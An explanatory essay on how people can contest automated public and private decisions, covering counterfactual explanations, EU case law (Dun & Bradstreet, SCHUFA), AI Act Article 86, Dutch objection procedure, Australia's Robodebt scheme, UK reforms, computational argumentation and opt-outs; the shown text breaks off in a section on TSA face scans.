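A counterfactual explanation tells people what small difference in their circumstances would have changed a model's decision about them. For example, a benefits office might write, "Had your income been €1,000 lower, you would have qualified." This explanation is short, and people can understand it without knowing how the model works. It can also help them decide what to do next.

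The explanation helps much less if the decision was wrong. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* criticises such methods for ignoring that a decision may rest on incorrect or incomplete data. If the office recorded the applicant's income incorrectly, it should correct its records, but the explanation suggests that she should earn less. The paper also objects that the methods give a single answer, allow no follow-up questions, and don't reveal the reasoning behind the result.

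The paper illustrates the problem with a simple model for granting loans. The model approves applicants who have been continuously employed, meaning they have a job and have taken no career breaks. Suppose it refuses a woman who took parental leave. She would learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have received the loan without the career break. She can't undo the break, and her real objection is to the rule that counts parental leave against her. She can argue against that rule more effectively if she can see it.

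How much explanation people need depends on what they dispute. The paper points out that an applicant can contest a refusal without any explanation, although knowing the reason would give her better arguments. To contest the model's reasoning in her case, she needs to see that reasoning. Anyone who contests the model as a whole, such as a regulator who suspects bias, needs an account of how it treats all applicants.

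A decision can also have several correct counterfactual explanations, and the operator chooses which to give. Suppose a city uses a model to score homes and inspects those that score at least 6. The model adds 3 points for a flat in the centre, 2 for a resident who lives alone and 2 for a resident under 35. A resident to whom all three apply scores 7, and would have avoided the inspection if any one of them had been different. The city could truthfully tell her that it would not have inspected her flat if it were outside the centre, without mentioning her age.

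Some counterfactual methods list only changes that people can make. This makes sense for advice, but it leaves out inputs such as birth date, which people are not responsible for and may object to most strongly. An operator that uses counterfactual explanations should therefore also list every personal characteristic that affected the result.

### Nine drivers and a cardboard charge point

Alfrink and his colleagues studied how people respond to explanations in a project on Amsterdam's smart charging stations, which vary charging speed with solar supply and grid demand. A design agency built a full-size cardboard copy of a charge point with a tablet on top. The screen listed the rules that governed charging speed, the current state of each rule and, once charging had started, its effect. One rule gave shared cars priority. At the end, a "receipt" showed how much electricity the driver had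 received and how the rules had changed during charging. The prototype didn't charge anything, and a researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control.

The researchers tested it over two days at a fast-charging site in the Netherlands, where they recruited nine drivers, seven men and two women. Each driver tried to start a charging session while thinking aloud, then answered questions in an interview. Between the two days, the team fixed some basic usability problems and switched the units for charging speed from amperes to kilowatts. The researchers then analysed the transcripts for themes and searched the project's documents for what its experts expected of transparency.

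The experts believed that truthful information about automated decisions would make the system transparent, so drivers could judge whether it treated them fairly. They also hoped this would help people accept smart charging.

Most drivers had little interest in the automation itself. The drivers reacted most strongly to the priority for shared cars, which none of them drove. One driver from Amsterdam accepted that the priority was good for sustainability but feared that politicians would take it further.

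Many found the explanations a burden. They wanted to plug in and leave, and most began the procedure in the wrong order because they had not read the instructions. Some said they would use the information to charge more cheaply or when there was more solar power, though others admitted they would probably not change their habits.

The explanations also made drivers expect control they did not have. Many mistook the rules on the screen for options they could select. One driver, on learning that he or she could not change anything, asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" Asked what they would do if they disagreed with the system, most said they would look for an ordinary charge point. Hardly anyone thought of trying to influence the people who ran the system, although one would have complained on Twitter. Alfrink concludes that transparency without a channel for objections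 reduces citizens to consumers, who can only go elsewhere.

Nine drivers are too few to represent a city, and these were mostly well educated and could afford electric cars. Because the prototype gave them no control, the study also cannot show whether they would have valued the explanations more if they could have acted on them. Above all, the system had not yet harmed any of them, so they had less reason to read an explanation than a driver who has been fined. One participant said she would be interested in how the system worked, but would rather see that afterwards. Alfrink also cites research in which transparency mattered mainly when a system had violated people's expectations. The study is therefore better evidence against explaining everything to everyone in advance than against explaining an adverse decision to the person it affects.

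### Whether people must understand a decision to contest it

Explanations are often a burden, but people may be able to contest decisions without them. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, argues that a person "need not know exactly how a decision was made" to challenge it as wrong or unfair. He distinguishes outward transparency, which includes honesty about a system's purpose, abilities and limits, from functional transparency about its inner workings. Operators can achieve outward transparency just by being honest, but machine learning often makes functional transparency difficult or impossible. He tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute in those cases.

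Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, sets a higher standard. He traces the legal idea of contesting to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the stage of a trial at which the parties called witnesses and fixed the terms of their dispute. People can't do this without knowing the specific reasons for a decision, and he argues that a right to contest would otherwise be little more than a right to complain.

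For many decisions, the two positions are compatible. The driver with a parking receipt can contest her fine without understanding the plate-reading software, but she needs to know that the city fined her for not paying, which is the sort of reason Sarra has in mind. Walmsley notes that other people aren't transparent in the way many demand of AI. A claimant can ask an official for reasons even though nobody can inspect the official's brain.

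A prediction is hard to contest when nobody can give reasons for it. In Walmsley's example, COMPAS, which bases its scores on 137 questions, gives a prisoner seeking parole a risk score of 80%. He can't contest the score the way a driver contests a parking fine by showing a receipt, because no present fact proves that a prediction about him is wrong. He can describe his new job and stable home, but without an explanation he can't tell whether the score already takes them into account.

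Walmsley proposes that the judge treat the score as one piece of evidence and hear the defendant's side. This is better than letting the score determine the outcome, but the judge, like the defendant, doesn't know what the score already includes. Walmsley observes that statistics can reveal discrimination against a group, but an operator can often defend a single discriminatory decision with a plausible argument. His proposal therefore works well when people have independent evidence but badly for opaque risk scores, which are among the systems he most wants to make contestable. If a public body can't give reasons for such a score, it should not use the score against anyone.

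### The judgment in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law is closer to Sarra's position than to Walmsley's. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2025. A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK after Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, used an automated procedure to rate her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the firm later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, and its only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

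An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough. But Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had met its obligations, even though it had provided nothing new. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of scores calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers.

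The CJEU chose a different standard. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Operators of complicated systems are not exempt from this duty. The CJEU based this right mainly on people's need to understand a decision before they can state their view or contest it.

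The word "actually" was important for CK because the firm now had to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result. However, the CJEU also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would do little for someone who objects to the rule. The judgment also does not clearly require an operator to defend its criteria, though a public body may have a separate duty to do so under national administrative law.

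The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision can still be covered when an official is involved. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that under the earlier SCHUFA judgment, a score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. It is less certain how this applies to a city that uses a score to choose homes for inspection.

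The GDPR expressly guarantees the right to contest an automated decision when it rests on a contract or on consent. In the public sector, legislation often authorises the decision instead. That legislation must provide suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not list them. Sarra argues that people must be able to contest these decisions too, because the right to defend oneself is fundamental. The right to an explanation does apply to these decisions, though legislation can restrict it where this is necessary and proportionate.

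### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This covers many decisions that an official makes with a system's help, so a benefits claimant could use the right even if an official had signed the refusal.

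Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and EU or national law can make exceptions. It doesn't cover systems for managing critical infrastructure, and it probably doesn't cover parking fines, because they don't clearly belong to any of the listed uses. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Without this notice, few people would know to ask for an explanation.

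The "main elements" of a decision could include the operator's grounds as well as its data, but the wording does not clearly require a justification. The date Article 86 takes effect is also open to argument. The article is in the Act's section on remedies, not among the requirements for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed, but it depends on the rules that define those systems, so claimants can't safely rely on it before those rules apply in December 2027.

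### Trade secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling CK anything more. The CJEU held that an operator that makes this claim must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The GDPR therefore did not allow an Austrian law that generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake.

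This procedure prevents a company from using secrecy to refuse all explanation, but it may be slow. CK obtained her first court ruling in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU decided the case in 2025. A family that has lost its benefit can't wait that long. A public body can avoid much of this problem by buying a system only if the supplier allows it to explain the results to the people affected.

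Operators also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. Walmsley gives the example of job applicants who add "Oxford" or "Cambridge" to a CV in invisible white text to get past screening software. This is a real risk when a system relies on an indirect sign that people can fake. But operators want some changes in behaviour. Drivers who charge their cars when the sun shines help Amsterdam's scheme work, and drivers who pay for parking because they know about the camera checks are obeying the rules.

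People also can't game a characteristic that they can't change. If Amsterdam uses a resident's birth date to decide whom to inspect, telling her won't help her change it. Fear of gaming is therefore no reason to conceal these inputs, which are the hardest to defend. It is a better reason to withhold the exact wording that makes a neighbour's report score highly, since people could use that wording to send inspectors to someone they dislike. An operator that cites gaming should have to identify which input people could fake, and withhold only the details that would help them fake it.

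## Objection and human review after a decision

Many public bodies handle objections to automated decisions through procedures they had long before they used AI. The Dutch procedure is fairly generous, so it gives a good idea of what an objection can achieve. It would apply to fines that follow from Amsterdam's holiday-rental model, which the city planned to pilot in 2020 before the pandemic caused delays. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that Amsterdam had still not deployed the model by January 2024. The following case is therefore invented, but the rules come from the Dutch General Administrative Law Act.

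### One objection from start to finish

Suppose a neighbour reports a resident for letting her flat to tourists. The model gives the report a high score, an inspector finds her two cousins there with suitcases and mistakes them for tourists, and the city fines her €8,700.

Anyone whose interests a decision directly affects can file an objection with the municipality that made it. The resident has six weeks to do so. She pays no fee, doesn't need a lawyer and can authorise someone else to act for her. She has to say why she disagrees and can send evidence, such as messages in which her cousins arranged the visit. Because the fine is a punishment, the municipality has to prove the violation.

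Objecting doesn't suspend the fine. If she can't afford to pay while she waits, she can ask a court for an interim order, but this means a second procedure and a court fee.

The city must normally offer her a hearing, usually with someone who had no part in preparing the fine. It must then reconsider the whole decision, not just check it for legal errors. It can cancel, reduce or keep the fine, and must give reasons. This normally takes six weeks, or twelve if the city consults an outside committee. If she loses, she can go to court.

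If she wins, the city returns her money. It contributes to the cost of professional legal help only if it acted unlawfully and she asked for the contribution in time, and it does not compensate her for the evenings she spent collecting messages.

Her file may still cause her problems after the fine is cancelled. The model uses data from earlier housing cases, including why the city closed each one. If nobody corrects that entry, the next report about her address could score higher because of a violation that never happened. Redress should therefore cover the operator's records as well as the money.

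The procedure also excludes one of the people most likely to feel wronged, a resident who is inspected but not fined. If the inspector had found nobody in the flat, the city would not have fined the resident. She could have complained about the visit but not lodged an objection, because the visit is not a formal decision under the Act.

### What makes a review more than a second look

The city could handle the cousins' case in several ways and call each of them a review. It could run the software again on the same data, which would produce the same score. It could ask a second official to read the file, but the file contains nothing about cousins. Or an official could listen to the resident, look at her messages and decide whether they are convincing.

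Only the last of these is contestation in Sarra's sense, because it is the only one in which someone replies to her argument. The official also needs the power to decide anew. A reviewer who can check only whether the inspector filled in the right form cannot get her money back, however sympathetic the reviewer is. An operator that wants to offer contestation therefore has to provide both an exchange of arguments and a reviewer who can change the decision in response.

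European data protection law does not spell out either requirement. Lyons and colleagues note that guidance on the GDPR suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision, but doesn't specify how to carry it out. An internal review is quick, cheap and suited to simple mistakes. It is poorly suited to challenging the operator's own policy, so people also need an independent body to turn to afterwards.

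People who object to a decision sometimes get no reply. Lyons and colleagues describe Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content or suspend them. Many had trouble with the process, and some complained that the platform never answered. Public bodies usually have a legal duty to answer, but a deadline does little if there are no consequences for missing it. The Dutch parents had a right to an answer about their childcare benefit, but they still had to wait for decisions.

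Huggins (2021) argues that judicial review in Australia does not fit automated decisions well, and that legal doctrine and regulation both need to change. In the 2018 Pintarich case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt, including the interest, if he paid a certain sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said he still owed interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. If courts require a mental process, people may be unable to rely on automated decisions or challenge them.

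The grounds for an objection can also be unclear. In an article for Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, Lyons and her co-authors ask on what grounds people could contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what it was supposed to do. The resident has a clear ground, because she can say that the city has its facts wrong. Someone who thinks the rule is unfair needs a reviewer with the power to make an exception, which reviewers often don't have.

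Counterfactual explanations help people change their circumstances to get a different decision from a model, which Lyons and colleagues, borrowing a term from computer science, call recourse. An appeal instead claims that the original decision was wrong. If a benefits office responds to an appeal with advice on how to qualify next year, it has offered recourse without addressing that claim.

### How many errors objections correct

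Suppose a public body makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 4,000 wrongly go against the person concerned. (All numbers in this example are invented.) If 10% of the people affected by these errors object, and 60% of their 400 objections succeed, the procedure corrects 240 errors, or 6% of them.

The share of errors corrected is the objection rate multiplied by the success rate, so it cannot exceed the objection rate. Even infallible reviewers would correct only 400 of the 4,000 errors, or 10%. The other 3,600 people would not benefit, because no reviewer would see their files.

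| Change to the procedure | People wronged who object | Objections that succeed | Errors corrected | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 60% | 240 | 6% |
| Perfect reviewers | 10% | 100% | 400 | 10% |
| Twice as many people object | 20% | 60% | 480 | 12% |
| Twice as many object, with better evidence | 20% | 80% | 640 | 16% |
| The operator reopens all 1,500 cases that share one fault | 10% | 60% | 1,650 | 41% |

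In the last row, the operator learns from successful objections that 1,500 of the 4,000 errors come from a single fault, such as an outdated income record. The operator finds and corrects every case with that fault, and objections correct 6% of the remaining 2,500 errors. This corrects far more errors than improving the reviewers does, and the people it helps don't have to object.

The averages also don't show whose errors go uncorrected. Suppose half of the 4,000 people are comfortable with official letters and object at a rate of 16%, while the rest object at a rate of 4%. The overall rate is still 10%, but if both groups' objections succeed equally often, the first group gets 192 errors corrected and the second only 48. Lyons and colleagues list cost, lack of time and not knowing one's rights as barriers to going to court, and add that automated decisions often affect vulnerable communities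 most.

Legal aid and representation help raise both the objection rate and the success rate. An adviser persuades people to object who would otherwise have paid, and knows which evidence the reviewer will want. If advisers raised the second group's objection rate to 16% and its success rate to 80%, the review would correct 256 of the errors affecting that group instead of 48. Perfect reviewers without any advisers would correct only 80. A public body with a limited budget should therefore probably fund help with objections, or find faults itself, before it hires more reviewers.

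The operator knows about the 240 corrections, but it can't estimate the total of 4,000 errors unless it checks a random sample of the decisions that nobody disputed. Without that check, it could truthfully report that 99.76% of its decisions were never corrected, even though 4% were wrong.

Figures are easiest to find for procedures that combine software with human decisions. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage, an American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Doctors often need an insurer's approval before treating a patient, and some insurers use software in these decisions. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers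 fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered.

Multiplying these rates shows that appeals changed between 9% and 10% of all refusals. The figures don't show how many of the remaining refusals were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor adds a missing document. They also don't separate refusals that involved software from those that didn't. But when more than four out of five appeals succeed, an insurer has good reason to look at the refusals that nobody appealed.

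### Which reviews people find fair

Researchers have mostly studied whether people find a review fair, which is easier to measure than whether it corrects errors. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake et al., 2022) asked participants to choose between review procedures that differed in who reviewed the decision, how the review worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Respondents to a separate survey rated human review with participation as the fairest. Their reasons included dignity and the chance that someone would fully understand their situation, but also the likelihood of winning.

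*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) follows up the last of these reasons. It starts from the theory that people want control over the process to improve their chances and expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

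This makes the preference for human reviewers a weaker argument than it first appears. Reviewers should respond to relevant evidence, but those who also respond to charm, fluency or tears will favour people who display them.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tried to separate the effects of explanations, human oversight and contestability. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional person whose bank had rejected an online application for a loan, either for a house or for a holiday. Some versions of the story explained the decision, and some had a bank employee check it if the software was not confident.

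The versions also differed in what Kim could do about the rejection. In one, Kim had no way to contest it. In another, Kim could object and add information, and the same system would assess the application again. In the third, Kim could ask a new human reviewer for a completely new decision, based only on the information the bank already had.

Explanations made the information seem fairer, and both ways of contesting the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The data were about seven times more probable if oversight made no difference to procedural fairness than if it did. In an exploratory analysis, oversight slightly reduced the impression that the process was consistent and unbiased.

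The gains were smaller on the questions closest to autonomy. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Kim's opportunity to express views at −1.84 on average when Kim could not contest the rejection. This rose to −0.81 when Kim could add information and to −0.65 when a new person would decide. The average rating of Kim's influence over the result rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30 in the same two cases. All of these averages are negative, so participants tended to think that Kim had little voice or influence even when Kim could contest the decision.

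The study's design may explain this. Kim could present new arguments to the original decision-maker or get a new decision-maker without presenting new arguments, but no version of the story offered both. Participants may have noticed that neither option was a proper hearing. When the researchers asked what would make the process fairer, 47 of the 267 wanted some way for applicants to discuss the decision with a person.

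The participants were judging a stranger's bank loan in about eight minutes, so the results may not carry over to someone who has lost a benefit. In an earlier study of content moderation by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the appeal designs tested made decisions seem fairer. More importantly, no one in the loan experiment contested anything, and there was no correct answer about whether Kim deserved the loan, so the experiment can't show whether either procedure would have corrected a mistake.

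A process that people consider fair can easily fail to correct errors. In the invented example, the public body could give all 400 people who object a patient hearing and a thoughtful letter, but still reject every objection. Many might still say that it had treated them fairly. It could instead reopen the 1,500 cases with the same fault, without hearing anyone, and correct more than six times as many errors as the objections do. People deserve both a hearing and correction, and an operator can't prove that it provides one by measuring the other.

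### What 21 people wanted from an objection

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues examined the decision subject's side more closely. In July and August 2023, they interviewed 21 people for about an hour each. All had rented out their homes for short stays, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Participants read an invented news item about the city's use of AI, then a letter in plain language warning them about illegal letting. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. Finally, they saw an information sheet about the system, listing factors that had raised their score. For example, the street added 3.87 points and the report's anonymity added 2.5.

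All 21 participants wanted to know why the system had singled them out, and they could not learn this from the list of factors. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it," one said. They wanted to know which rule they had broken and what evidence the city had.

Participants' next step depended on their situation. Someone who had broken the rules would accept a well-supported warning, and someone with a licence could send a copy. The hardest case was a person who had never let the home, because it is difficult to prove that something did not happen. Some participants began to question the system itself, but only in this case. Those who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they would not have known what to do with the information. Those who had worked on fairness in AI wanted to dispute the weights and the way developers had built the model.

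Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, whom they expected to listen and to handle unusual situations. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and would know about similar cases. Several thought people could realistically challenge the system as a whole only as a group. One said that if more people got the letter, they could form a consortium, but a single recipient would not start by trying to discredit the AI.

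People can act as a group only if they can compare their letters. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* warns that some explanation methods can give very different explanations to two people with similar data. Two neighbours whom the model flagged for the same reason might then conclude that their cases had nothing in common. An operator that wants people to discover shared faults should test whether similar cases receive similar explanations.

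Participants valued the right to object but resented having to use it. They agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time if the system flagged them wrongly. One suggested that the city should contact people before sending a warning, discuss the reasons with them, and stop the system from flagging them again if the first flag was wrong. This proposal is much like asking officials to look for the missing facts themselves, and it would help people who never object.

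The sample was small and unusual. The researchers recruited partly through posters at their university and personal contacts, and nine of the 21 participants had a background in computer science or engineering. Even these participants wanted an expert to help them, and a less educated person facing a real fine would probably need at least as much help.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, kept issuing false welfare debts after people had successfully disputed some of them. Its software used a fixed calculation that anyone could have done by hand, not machine learning.

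Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office knew only their total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. If the figures didn't match, the software could divide that total evenly between the fortnights. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The software spreads her yearly income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. She appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she correctly reported no income, and the government demands repayment.

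In its July 2023 *Report*, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Staff had previously used a mismatch as a reason to investigate, for example by asking an employer for records. Robodebt moved the burden of proof to recipients. The government wrote to them and left them to explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. They often no longer had any records, and if they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the averaged figure could become a debt.

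Some people appealed against debts that the government had calculated by averaging their income, and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal could decide each case anew, so these people had everything they needed to contest a decision. But rulings at this level were not public and did not bind the government in other cases. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's next level, which published its decisions, but it did not, and it continued to raise debts by averaging.

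The decisive Federal Court case against the government needed a lawyer. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, brought it on behalf of Deanna Amato, who had received such a debt. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was not valid. In May 2020, by then also facing a class action, it announced that it would repay people whose debts were based on averaging. In approving the class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

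The refunds reached hundreds of thousands of people who had never objected, because the government identified them from its own records, as it could have done in 2017. An operator that loses a case should have to say publicly whether the same fault affects other people and, if so, reopen their cases. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government services, with a clear route to review and with rules and algorithms open to independent experts.

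### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main rule on solely automated decisions, allows an organisation to make significant decisions this way only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises them. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view, and contest the decision.

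Public bodies mostly rely on a law to authorise automated decisions, so the safeguards depend on the country. The Dutch act that implements the GDPR lets public bodies automate decisions that are necessary for their tasks, provided that the decisions are not based on profiling. The act expressly lists human intervention and the right to contest among the safeguards for private organisations that make such decisions, but not for public bodies, where the ordinary objection procedure provides most of that protection. The general rules for Dutch authorities therefore protect the fined resident better than the special rules on automation.

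The word "solely" leaves a gap, which the EU's Court of Justice partly closed in its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely customers are to repay. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and the agency explained only in general terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

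The court treated the score itself as an automated decision, provided that the bank relies heavily on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no protection, because the bank could not have explained a calculation it didn't know, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. This part of the judgment is more valuable for people who never object, because a regulator can act on it without waiting for a complaint.

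By the same reasoning, a public agency probably can't escape Article 22 by having one office calculate a score and another follow it. But the case concerned a separate company and a contract, while a city usually calculates its own scores and asks its own officials to consider them.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 in a package on data rules, separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act. The proposal would keep the same three grounds, but an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter more to banks and insurers than to public bodies, which would still need a law authorising such decisions.

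### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

Organisations no longer need one of the three special grounds for most automated decisions. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin, and therefore to many decisions about disability benefits. Whenever an organisation makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must inform people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it.

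The right to contest a decision no longer depends on its legal ground, which is an improvement for people who deal with public bodies. But the new articles don't expressly promise a new decision, which is a step back. Under the previous British law, a public body that relied on legal authorisation had to notify people in writing, and they had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated. Under the new articles, a public body might claim to comply by having an official read the objection and confirm the result.

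The larger change is that the law now protects people less before a decision and relies more on them to object afterwards. If about one person in ten objects, a safeguard that depends on an objection can't replace one that applies to everybody. British public bodies that automate more decisions under the new rules should therefore also check a sample of the decisions that nobody disputed.

### Whether a machine can hear an objection

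Human reviewers are expensive, which is one reason some computer scientists want software to handle part of the exchange with a person who objects to a decision. Sarra defines contesting a decision in a way that excludes this, because he thinks a machine can only explain its results, not argue about them.

By contrast, *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* describes a contestable system as one that can explain itself, interact with the person who objects, assess that person's grounds, and change its own decision process if those grounds are good. In the paper's loan example, an applicant could reply that her employer had encouraged her to take a career break for training, and the system would revise its rule to allow for such cases.

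Computational argumentation, the field that the paper draws on, represents a dispute as a network of arguments that support or attack each other. In one common version, each argument has a starting score between 0 and 1. If a claim has a starting score b, one supporting argument of strength s and one attacking argument of strength a, its final score is:

b + (1 − b)(s − a), if s is at least as large as a

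b − b(a − s), if a is larger

A driver stopped outside a pharmacy because her passenger felt faint, and she was fined. The software scores the claim that the fine is justified. The claim starts at 0.5, and the fine stands if the final score is above 0.5. (All the scores are invented.) Her failure to pay supports the claim with a strength of 0.9, which raises its score to 0.95. She objects that there was a medical emergency. The objection has a strength of 0.8 and lowers the claim's score to 0.55, so the fine stands. She then uploads a receipt from the pharmacy, which supports her objection with a strength of 0.9 and raises the objection's strength from 0.8 to 0.98. The claim's score drops to 0.46, and the software cancels the fine.

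This gives the driver more than an explanation, because she can see which argument defeated hers, add another and watch the result change. But the result depends on scores the designer chose. If the designer had given pharmacy receipts a strength of 0.4, because people also buy shampoo at pharmacies, the claim would have scored 0.51 and the driver would have had to pay. She and the city disagree about whether a receipt is good enough evidence of an emergency, and the designer decided that in advance.

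Until recently, such systems also needed people to enter the arguments in a form that software could handle. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl, Gorur and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the arguments for and against a claim and to give each a starting score. A formal calculation like the one above then determines the verdict. A user who disagrees can change a score or add an argument. The method was tested on whether factual claims were true, which is very different from a dispute between a claimant and an authority, but it removes the need for a designer to foresee every argument. However, a language model chooses the starting scores, and it may be hard to examine why it gave an argument 0.9 rather than 0.4.

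Sarra's objection goes too far if it means that software can't respond to arguments at all, since the software changed its decision when the driver gave a reason. The objection is much more convincing when someone is challenging the rule itself. In the loan example, the system changes the bank's rule about career breaks, which a bank may allow. But a benefits office can't let its software change the conditions for a benefit in response to one claimant's good argument, because only the legislature may change them. The claimant needs an answer from someone who can defend the rule, make a lawful exception or tell those responsible for the rule that it is causing harm.

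A public body could let the software accept objections but leave every rejection to an official. The driver would get her money back within minutes of uploading the receipt. If the software did not accept her objection, an official with the power to decide anew would hear her, preferably before looking at the software's score. Some people would send false receipts, so the operator would have to check a sample, and the arrangement suits a parking fine better than a large benefit payment. But if objecting took only two minutes and a photograph, many more than one in ten of the people the system has wronged would probably object.

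## Opting out of automated decisions

An opt-out lets people refuse an automated decision before it is made, without showing that the system has made a mistake or even giving a reason. People who object instead have to wait until the software has decided against them.

Only three of the 36 codes in the Harvard comparison include an opt-out, and these vary in strength. Smart Dubai, the emirate's digital government office, asks operators to "consider" one "where appropriate", so an operator that considers the idea and rejects it has complied. The European Commission's expert group on AI makes a stronger demand, that systems leave people a meaningful opportunity for choice. But this mainly concerns how designers divide work between people and machines, and it doesn't clearly entitle a benefits claimant to have an official decide instead.

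Cost may be one reason opt-outs are so rare. An operator that offers one has to keep a complete second procedure running for people who may never use it, while override only adds a step to the existing procedure and human review needs staff only for the people who object. Another possible reason is that the codes cover every kind of AI, including uses that individuals can't opt out of, such as the software that times traffic lights. Even Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording suggests a personal choice, works as a general prohibition with exceptions.

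### When refusal is a real choice

An opt-out gives people control only if they learn of it in time to use it, the alternative is available and no worse, and they face no penalty or suspicion for refusing. The Biden White House's non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) comes close to this standard. It recommends a brief, clear notice of the right to opt out and a human alternative that is timely and not unreasonably burdensome, and says that people who opt out should not be "disadvantaged for that choice".

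The Blueprint also describes how Colorado required people applying for unemployment benefits to verify their identity with a smartphone and had no human alternative readily available. Applicants could refuse, but they then received no benefits.

Even a good opt-out changes less with a government than with a shop, because a taxpayer can't choose another tax office. If she opts out of its software, the same office still applies the same tax law to her, using another method. Opting out therefore helps only if she objects to the method rather than the law, for example because she doesn't want a computer to analyse her face.

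When people opt out, a public body is also under less pressure to improve. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the example of Nigeria's railways in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Dissatisfied customers sent their goods by lorry instead. The railways did not improve, because they could rely on public money and had lost the customers most likely to complain. Unlike the railways, a benefits office loses no revenue when claimants avoid its software, though it has more files to process by hand.

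### Face scans at American airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, lets them opt out of face scans. At the checkpoint, a machine reads a traveller's licence or passport and a camera photographs their face. Software turns both faces into numerical templates and compares them. If they are too different, an officer may ask the traveller to try again or may check the documents by hand. By April 2025, the TSA had more than 2,100 of these machines at more than 250 airports, according to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID images*.

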